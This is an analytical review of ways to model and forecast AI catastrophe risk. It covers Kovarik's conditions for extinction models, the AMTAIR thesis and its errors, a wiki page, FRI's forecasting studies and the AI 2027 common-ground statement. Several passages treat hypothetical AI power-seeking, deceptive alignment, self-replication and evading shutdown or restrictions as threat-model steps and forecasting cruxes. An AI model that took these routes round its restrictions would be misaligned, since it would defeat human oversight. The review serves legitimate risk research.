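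Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set a different test, for models that would let researchers examine the mechanism itself. They considered the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They took no position on whether it is true, and asked what a model must contain to evaluate one argument for it. If someone argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon is useless for judging the argument, however accurate it is otherwise. Kovarik and colleagues arrived at five conditions:

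1. Someone must have designed or chosen the model as a reasonably accurate picture of its subject. Chess is a good model of chess but not of a medieval war.
2. The things people care about must not be basic elements of the model. If an AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model assumes away the difficulty of defining harm.
3. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
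4. Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
5. The AI must have at least one way round its restrictions. It might work through other agents that react flexibly, copy itself, attack restrictions that are part of its environment, or exploit effects its designers did not know about.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a different argument for extinction might need a somewhat different list. They also conflict with another requirement for rigorous theory, that experts be able to find a strategy for the AI and prove that it is nearly the best. The real world meets all five conditions, but nobody can do this for it. Experts can do it for simple games, but those leave out the features that matter. Experiments might avoid the mathematics, but they could require building the systems that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues concluded that current scientific methods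 might be unable to show whether the danger is real.

The probability models fail the second condition because "misaligned goal" and "catastrophe" are only labels on their nodes. They can combine people's judgments about whether a goal would be misaligned, but they cannot show how a particular goal would lead to harm. Kovarik and colleagues left open the possibility of dividing the question into independent parts, each with a manageable model. A small model might then test the reasoning behind one node, such as whether an AI could get around a particular kind of restriction, without representing everything else.

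## Building probability models from text with language models

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* describes a map that the MTAIR team built by hand from an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. The map began to go out of date before anyone had filled in its numbers. For example, its evidence on mesa-optimisation includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

Meyer's master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), a system meant to turn written arguments into formal models using a language model. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimates that formally modeling one argument by hand takes 200 to 400 expert-hours, and that updating the model later means rebuilding nearly all of it. He claims that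 AMTAIR does in minutes what used to take weeks.

The figure in hours includes consulting experts, eliciting their probabilities and checking the result, while the figure in minutes covers only the extraction from a text. Meyer writes in *Appendix L* that he also spent hundreds of hours on the language model's instructions, though he can reuse them for other texts.

### From a paragraph to a network

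AMTAIR uses a language model (Meyer used GPT-4 and Claude) to write down a text's claims and how they affect one another, and then to add probabilities. Ordinary software turns the result into a Bayesian network and draws it as an interactive diagram.

The first stage uses ArgDown, an existing notation in which each claim has a name and a short description, with reasons for or against it indented below. Meyer changed the notation so that the indented lines give the claim's causes instead. This suits a model meant for testing policies, but it leaves no obvious place for evidence that is not a cause. For example, a strictly causal map would have to leave out the MTAIR map's nodes for what human evolution suggests about AI progress.

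The chapter on the system's design, *AMTAIR*, follows a three-sentence passage through both stages. The language model turns the passage into four nodes joined by three arrows.

| In the passage | In the map |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence "will likely lead to" rapid self-improvement | Arrow from AGI development to intelligence explosion |
| The explosion "could result in" systems that seek resources and preserve themselves | Arrow from intelligence explosion to power-seeking behaviour |
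| "Without solved alignment", this behaviour poses existential risks | Arrow from power-seeking behaviour to existential risk |

The map has no node for alignment, although the danger described in the passage depends on it. Anyone who used the map to decide whether to fund alignment research would find that the research made no difference. The map also omits the words "likely" and "could", because an arrow shows only that one thing influences another. The second stage has to recover the strength of that influence.

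For that stage Meyer invented BayesDown, which adds probabilities to each ArgDown entry. The software lists the probabilities the network needs as questions, and the language model answers them. In the example, existential risk has a probability of 0.65 if AI systems seek power and 0.001 if they do not, and an overall probability of 0.10. If p is the probability of power-seeking, then

0.10 = 0.65p + 0.001(1 − p),

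so p is about 0.15. The passage contains none of these numbers.

### Who supplied the probabilities

Meyer intended the language model to use the writer's stated probability where there is one. Otherwise it should convert the writer's words into numbers, so that "very likely" becomes about 0.85 and "at least 30%" becomes a range from 0.30 to 1. If the text gives no indication of probability, AMTAIR assumes the greatest uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no claim is an even chance.

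He describes that last rule as conservative, but a 50% chance can be a very high estimate for a step towards catastrophe. The rule also makes the result depend on how many steps the language model divides the argument into, much as Grossi's results depended on the number of safety layers.

For the structure, Meyer tells the language model to reveal the author's own causal model and not to improve it. For the probabilities, however, he tells it that it is an expert in probabilistic reasoning and should "estimate" them. The printed instructions for this second stage have slots for the questions and the ArgDown map, but none for the original text. Unless someone attaches the document separately, the language model must base its estimates on the names and descriptions of the nodes alone.

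A textbook example shows two things that can go wrong. Rain wets the grass, a sprinkler also wets it, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. From this description, AMTAIR assigns a probability of 0.01 to the sprinkler running in the rain, which is a strong reading of "usually". It also uses eighteen questions for a network that needs only seven probabilities. Any other probabilities follow from those seven, so the extra answers can contradict them.

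The probabilities in AMTAIR's example table are inconsistent. Rain has a probability of 0.2, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't, so the overall probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322. The table lists 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass, so the two values appear to be swapped. A correct calculation would ignore these redundant values, but the code for the diagram prints them on the nodes.

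### The test on Carlsmith's report

Meyer's main test was Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. AMTAIR turned the report into a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows and generated over 100 questions. According to Meyer, the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. A network of that size with yes-or-no nodes needs at least 59 separate probabilities, and Carlsmith's argument has six, so most of the probabilities in the "Carlsmith" network must have come from the language model.

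For example, the table for the deployment node gives the probability that developers deploy a potentially misaligned system as 0.90 if incentives are strong and the AI deceives them, 0.75 with strong incentives alone, 0.60 with deception alone and 0.30 with neither. These are plausible guesses, but they came from GPT-4 or Claude, and none of them is among Carlsmith's six estimates.

Even the numbers that do come from Carlsmith can end up in the wrong place. The network gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208 and catastrophe, if disempowerment happens, a probability of 0.95. Multiplying these gives about 20 per cent, but the network lists 5 per cent for catastrophe. The network likely uses the figure for Carlsmith's third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, instead of the figure for the fifth, disempowerment. The product of his first three estimates, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40, is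 exactly 0.208. The figure for disempowerment is 5.4 per cent, which would have given the listed 5 per cent for catastrophe.

The thesis is not a reliable standard for catching such errors. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists Carlsmith's estimates twice, once in the text and once in the footnotes, and the two lists differ from each other and from his report. The footnotes replace his 80 per cent for incentives with 70 per cent for deployment despite misalignment. The estimates in the text multiply to 6.4 per cent, but Meyer gives the total as about 5 per cent.

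### What is known about accuracy

To check AMTAIR, two people experienced in formal logic made their own extractions from Carlsmith's report and from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on the dangers of near-term AI. For Carlsmith's report, Meyer describes high agreement on the main causal relationships and says AMTAIR's probabilities fell within the range of the human readings. He does not say how many nodes or arrows matched, or give an error rate. He thinks the system would be useful at 70 to 80 per cent structural accuracy, and he leaves a full evaluation to future work.

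For the other paper, Meyer reports how well the two people agreed. They identified nearly the same core nodes and relationships, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes. Their closer agreement on structure supports Meyer's decision to separate structure from probabilities, because a person can check the structure without settling the probabilities. Comparing the two people does not show how often AMTAIR finds the structure they both found.

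Meyer describes the failures that led to this design. In his first attempt, half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities had no discernible connection to the source, and repeated runs on the same text produced different structures. In *Discussion*, he adds that the system still depends on explicit wording. If a writer says that alignment may be achievable but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient, AMTAIR might extract the claims about alignment and incentives but miss the connection between them, which is the writer's point.

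He suggests treating differences between runs as a sign that the text is ambiguous. This is a good use of a language model, since few people would map the same report ten times by hand. But agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the text is clear, because a model trained on many arguments about AI risk may add the same familiar link each time, whether or not the writer made it.

Measuring accuracy is difficult even in principle. Meyer points out in *Appendix M* that reasonable experts disagree about the basic structure of an argument, so there may be no single correct map to compare with. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), which describes a similar pipeline for turning text into graphs, notes that researchers in the field have not agreed on what counts as an argument or how to evaluate one.

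For simpler texts, *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.94 for finding the parts of arguments in a standard collection of essays, and 0.81 for classifying the relations between statements in a collection of short argumentative texts. The F1 score combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The two scores come from different collections, so the gap between them doesn't prove that relations are harder to extract than claims.

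A score of 0.81 would still be a problem for a risk model. If each arrow independently had an 81 per cent chance of being right, a path of five arrows would have only a 35 per cent chance of being entirely right. A long report with unstated assumptions is probably harder for a language model than a short text, although newer models may well do better than the ones Meyer used.

*The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes a method that avoids two of AMTAIR's weaknesses. A language model first lists the nouns in a text, then decides which of them are causal variables, then looks for a causal link between each pair. It can quote the words that justify each decision, so a reader can check whether a link came from the writer. The resulting "fuzzy cognitive map" can contain loops, unlike a Bayesian network. However, its arrows represent strengths of influence rather than conditional probabilities, so the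 map can predict the pattern a system settles into but not the probability of a catastrophe.

### Testing a policy by changing a node

Meyer hopes that governments will use extracted networks to compare policies. In his example, a law requires AI systems to pass a safety certification before release. He starts with a 0.7 probability that developers deploy a misaligned system, assumes that certification is 80 to 90 per cent effective, and lowers the probability to between 0.1 and 0.2. The risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

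The example is hypothetical, and its result mostly follows from its assumption. When probabilities are multiplied together, reducing one by three-quarters reduces the product by three-quarters, whatever the others are. Any evidence for the result would have to come from the estimate of effectiveness, which Meyer bases loosely on similar regulations in other fields.

The answer would mean more than that only if the arrows were causal in the world, and not just in the writer's account of it. As with the MTAIR map, users would also have to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. In the wet-grass network, seeing the sprinkler on lowers the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.006, because people rarely run it in the rain. But turning the sprinkler on doesn't affect the weather, so the probability of rain should stay at 0.2. Software can calculate this correctly by deleting the arrows into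 a node before setting it, a method Meyer takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

The rest of the network would also have to stay the same after the policy takes effect. Certification might push development into countries without it, or make developers less careful because they expect the examiners to catch mistakes. The policy would also have to work on the systems that create the risk. Suppose half of all misaligned systems are deceptive and pass every test, while certification stops 90 per cent of the others. If both kinds are equally dangerous, the risk falls by 45 per cent, from 5 per cent to 2.75 per cent, rather than to 1.2 per cent.

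A more promising suggestion is to test the same policy in networks extracted from several writers' texts. If the policy reduced the risk in Carlsmith's network and raised it in Christiano's, the networks would differ on a crux. But if the same language model had filled in most of the probabilities in both, the networks could give similar results just because of that. To rule this out, someone would need to record which probabilities came from each writer and vary the rest.

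### The Longterm Wiki

Longterm Wiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe* is a page in an online reference on AI risk, which has linked pages on scenarios, disputed claims and parameters. The links have short summaries and quality scores out of 100, and many sources have star ratings. Some summaries are just notes that the page contains only a placeholder and its substance can't be evaluated, which suggests that a program wrote them and nobody removed them. The page lists homestarrunner.com, the site of a comic web cartoon, as the scenario's "official website".

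The ratings do not reflect errors of this kind. A citation labelled "Nayebi 2024" has three stars out of five, although none of its three listed authors is called Nayebi. The stars seem to depend on where a source appeared, so a reader can't use them to judge whether it supports the claim beside it.

The page also contains a small probability model in which six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. EA Crux Project's *Misaligned Catastrophe*, apparently an earlier version of the page, has the same six conditions with different numbers.

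| Condition | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is fundamentally hard | 40% | 45% |
| Deceptive alignment is undetectable | 35% | 40% |
| Racing dominates | 55% | 60% |
| People ignore warning signs | 45% | 50% |
| Shutdown becomes impossible | 30% | 35% |
| Power-seeking emerges robustly | 50% | 55% |
| Product | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Stated risk | 5–25% | 5–25% |

All six estimates rise by exactly five points, which would be unlikely if each reflected new evidence about its own condition. The product doubles, but the stated risk stays the same. According to the later version, the product is too low because the conditions are related, a catastrophe may not need all of them, and it could happen in several ways. These are sound reasons for an estimate above 1 per cent, but the 5–25 per cent range isn't calculated from them. The page describes this range as consistent with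 expert surveys, and if the range came from those surveys, the six probabilities add no support for it.

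## Forecasting experiments designed to find cruxes

Most of the numbers in the maps described so far came from individual authors or from experts who answered separately. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, instead brought together people with opposing views. It asked them to argue and to look for questions whose answers would change their minds.

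### The gap in the 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of discussion. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a less extreme catastrophe, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about extinction from other causes, such as nuclear weapons, but the difference was largest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much.

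The two groups often agreed about near-term developments. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the groups were about equally accurate and that both had underestimated AI progress.

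Some readers thought the tournament had failed to convey the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little. Others complained that discussion had tailed off, or that the experts knew too little about machine learning. One participant admitted that he was unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI advances were hype, because he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten such people existed.

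### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller experiment to test these explanations. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first of these concerned participants.

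The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

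They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Range before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% |

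Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with even this small shift. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they were less worried because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than expected.

The groups seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and its list for the other side largely matched the other side's own. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned participants attributed the same two arguments to them. One concerned participant countered the first argument by saying that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Nate Soares had made the same objection to Joseph Carlsmith's six steps.

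Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the disagreement between the groups was not due to ignorance or too little contact. However, a person can summarise an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. Even so, it is now harder to maintain that superforecasters would share the experts' concern if they spent more time on the arguments.

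### Measuring how good a crux is

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned 33 into forecasting questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four for more careful forecasts that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers used those answers to calculate the risk if the event did not happen.

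They then needed a way to rank the questions. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the question. The distance between a revised probability p and an earlier probability q is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

using logarithms to base 10. Value of information is the average distance a person expects their estimate to move once they learn the answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)).

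Logarithms give more weight to changes in small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted this because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent was often more significant than one from 15 to 18 per cent.

People who are nearly certain whether the catastrophe will happen have little left to learn, so the study also gives each question's value as a percentage of the value of learning the outcome itself. A question that scores 2 per cent is worth a fiftieth as much to the person as knowing whether the catastrophe will happen.

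Value of discrimination, the other measure, compares two people. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a).

The disagreement between two forecasters is measured, roughly, by adding up how much forecasting accuracy each would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other is right. The value of discrimination of a question is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. It is positive if they should expect to end up closer together and negative if they should expect to end up further apart.

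### One crux in numbers

The question that did most to reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, a total of 121 pairs. For 49 of these pairs, one of two nearly identical versions of the question was the best available crux.

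They illustrate it with two participants, given the aliases Yael and Blake. This pair was in the middle when pairs were ranked by how much of their disagreement the answer to the question would remove.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

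The question's value of information is 0.0032 for Yael, or 1.35 per cent of the maximum, but only about 0.01 per cent of the maximum for Blake, because neither answer would change his view much.

To calculate what the two should expect together, the study needs a single probability for "yes". It uses the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2 per cent. Their disagreement G is 0.493 now. It would rise to 0.696 after a "yes" and fall to 0.401 after a "no", so its expected value is

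0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466.

That is a reduction of a little over 5 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap falls from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but they calculate this by applying the percentage from the logarithmic scale to the ordinary gap. Weighting 30.3 and 19.2 directly gives 21.7 points. By either calculation, one of the best questions the study found would narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

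Most of the expected convergence between the groups comes from a "no", which would make Yael somewhat less worried but hardly change Blake's estimate, so they wouldn't meet in the middle. The expected convergence also depends on whose probability of "yes" is used. With Yael's 31.5 per cent, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, so she shouldn't expect any convergence. With Blake's 15 per cent, it is 20.9 points. Someone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate should have lowered it already, so two people can expect to converge only if they disagree about what the evidence will be.

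An ideal crux is an event whose likelihood people dispute, though they agree on what it would mean for the risk. In an invented example from the study, Alice puts the risk at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40 per cent. Both would put it at 90 per cent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1 per cent if it did not. Alice thinks such growth has a 1 per cent chance and Bob thinks it has a 44 per cent chance, so learning whether it happens would remove 99 per cent of their disagreement. The real participants had no crux this good. They disagreed about how likely many events were, but also about what those events would mean for the risk.

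### What would change each side's mind

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people and may not be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
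|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
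| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

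Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned participants' question was about Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Participants may simply have been deferring to these people, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they took a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. If so, the question predicts participants' beliefs well but does little to show what they disagree about, because it doesn't specify that evidence.

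The question about alignment researchers would also widen the disagreement between the groups. Riley, a concerned participant whose estimate was 30 per cent, would drop to 15 per cent if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34 per cent if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001 per cent either way. Both thought the researchers were more likely not to halve their estimates, so the pair's disagreement should grow by about 10 per cent on the study's measure. Another sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

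The groups' five best questions had nothing in common except the importance of their peers. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress on alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI would seek power outside thought experiments. Research that settled one group's main doubts might therefore not change the other group's views.

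Some commonly debated questions mattered little. More than half of each group thought that faster American growth had no bearing on the risk, partly because growth of 4 per cent a year would not be very unusual. The groups disagreed strongly about whether the US would require testing, but the typical member of either group would not change their estimate of the risk either way.

In this research, a question scores low as a crux if its most revealing answer is very unlikely, which is a stricter sense of "crux" than most discussions use. The study calls unlikely but alarming events "red flags". One example is AI causing two disasters by 2030 that kill large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this about a 0.25 per cent chance of happening, but would put the risk at 1.3 per cent if it did, thirteen times the original estimate.

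Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently give more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1 per cent or higher, which limits how likely any question is to raise their estimate much. Rosenberg and colleagues add that 2030 may be too early to reveal much about 2100, or that the participants may have missed better questions. They did not ask what people would believe if several events happened together, so there is no way to add up the effects of separate cruxes.

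### Agreement over a thousand years

If events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement, the groups might differ about what comes later. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. Like the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions, the sceptics expected AI to become very capable. But the groups disagreed about when AI would have as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics said never.

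The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. The last few per cent of tasks may be important and hard to automate, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. Robots may lag far behind software, and an AI probably needs physical abilities to take control of resources. People may also decide against using a powerful system or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group.

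At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI or its misuse, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

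The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100 per cent because each figure is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the last row that the groups put the risk over a thousand years at 40 and 30 per cent. They regard this as substantial evidence that long-term expectations, especially about timing, explain much of the disagreement.

The survey both widened the set of outcomes and lengthened the period, however, and the wider set seems to matter at least as much as the longer period. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, still before 2100, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to 3023 reduced the ratio to 1.3. Much of the original gap therefore concerned whether a disaster would be total and permanent. The groups were still far apart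 on some partial disasters. For an event in which AI kills more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent.

Many of the sceptics thought of themselves as concerned about the risk. One called a 1 per cent risk high, and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. People who disagree this much about the probability may disagree less about what to do.

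### Different views of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute also considered whether the disagreement goes beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, such as those of large mammals on most continents, and thought humanity's prospects would be poor once something much more intelligent existed. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous.

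This explanation would account for why an agreed theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25 to 2 per cent and leave the sceptics' estimate unchanged. But it is based on what participants wrote, and the study did not test whether the same people would divide in the same way over a different subject. FRI suggested testing this with a similar project on another dispute. It was also curious about personality, since the sceptics had spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines.

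### Small groups and disputed wording

Each group had only eleven people, so most of the rankings are fragile. The organisers' analysis found that only a few questions stayed near the top after allowing for chance. The organisers had also chosen participants who strongly disagreed, so the size of the gap reflects that selection rather than how widely experts in general disagree. Few participants initially put the risk between 1 and 10 per cent, and people with such estimates might have found different cruxes.

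Two questions appeared in both a ten-minute and a one-hour version, which gives a rough check on the answers. The concerned group's median probability that evaluators would find dangerous abilities was 40 per cent in the short version and 25 per cent in the long one. The difference was more serious for the question about escalating disasters. In the short version, the group's median risk was 37 per cent if the disasters happened and 23 per cent if they did not. In the long version, the figures were 17 and 23 per cent, so the disasters now implied lower risk instead of higher. Most of the 33 questions had only a short version.

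The wording of a question also affected whether it counted as a crux. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power. But for the median participant in either group, learning whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this would not have changed their view. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who judged them. A reader commenting on LessWrong about the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion for resolving a question was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

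Participants' existing beliefs could also affect how they interpret a question. If asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system that defies governments, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial case that technically qualifies. They would then give different answers because they were imagining different events.

Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took account of everything an event would reveal about the world, so the answers, like the arrows in the MTAIR map, also need not show what participants thought the event would cause. For example, a forecaster who becomes more worried after a strict new AI law passes does not necessarily oppose it, because its passage may be a sign that something alarming has happened.

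Participants disagreed about how explosive economic growth, one of the outcomes they were asked to forecast for 2070, would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought a year of more than 15 per cent world growth would make catastrophe more likely, because it would be a sign of very powerful AI. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, because it would show that people had kept such AI under control. The other four, all sceptics, thought it made no difference. Each of the first two views had supporters among both the sceptics and the other participants.

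Finally, the study's definition of existential catastrophe left out futures in which AI permanently takes power but keeps humans alive. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the study partly because they shifted probability from extinction to that kind of takeover. A reader of FRI's summary shared the concerned group's general outlook but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI, and found the emphasis on extinction misleading. People with such views look less worried in this study than they would in Carlsmith's argument, where permanent disempowerment is the main step.

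### Conditional trees

Asking about each event separately hides how one answer can change the importance of the next, so a conditional tree puts the questions in sequence. McCaslin and colleagues tested this method by interviewing 21 AI experts and three skilled forecasters. They asked for questions whose answers would measurably affect estimates of AI risk. The 2023 collaboration also drew on cruxes that experts had proposed for this project.

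The first question divides the future into two branches, each with its own probability for the next event. In the invented example below, a person puts the overall risk at 20 per cent. The first question is whether evaluators find by 2030 that AI can evade shutdown, and the second is whether governments then enforce a halt to development.

| Evaluators find the ability? | Governments enforce a halt? | Probability of this path | Risk on this path |
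|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (25%) | Yes (50%) | 12.5% | 22% |
| Yes (25%) | No (50%) | 12.5% | 60% |
| No (75%) | Yes (10%) | 7.5% | 4% |
| No (75%) | No (90%) | 67.5% | 14% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives the original 20 per cent. The risk is 41 per cent after a "yes" to the first question and 13 per cent after a "no". The value of information can be calculated separately for each branch, and the question about a halt is about fifteen times as informative after a "yes" as after a "no". Someone using this tree to follow the news would therefore have reason to pay much more attention to negotiations between governments once the evaluators' report had settled the first question as "yes".

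A tree is easier to fill in than a full Bayesian network because it concentrates on a few informative questions. But two yes-or-no questions produce four paths, and ten would produce 1,024, so somebody has to choose which branches are worth extending. The choice depends on whose forecast the tree is for. In the 2023 study, a tree for the concerned group might have begun with a question about alignment research, but that question would have been nearly useless to the sceptics.

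### A joint statement by opponents

Two groups of writers attempted a similar exercise without scoring forecasts. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then advances extremely fast. That month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

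That July, members of both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which both sides agreed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft, and the magazine Asterisk published the piece in November.

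The statement depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until such systems exist. They thought AI might reach top scores on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side held this view only narrowly, with median dates of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

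The two sides also agree on many policies. Both think that because nobody has solved alignment, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling critical infrastructure. They also agree that developers should be open about their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and that governments need enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. Both think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, although they disagree about whether it is likely.

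Kapoor and Narayanan's disagreement with *AI 2027* begins with how strong AGI could be built. They think it would require long experience of the real world, which limits how fast progress can go. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will accelerate progress dramatically once it has automated AI research. The two sides therefore interpret test scores differently. Kapoor and Narayanan think a system could beat every programming test without being ready to replace programmers, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The other side accepts that tests exaggerate practical ability, but thinks the gap is smaller and that some tests show how close the automation of AI research is.

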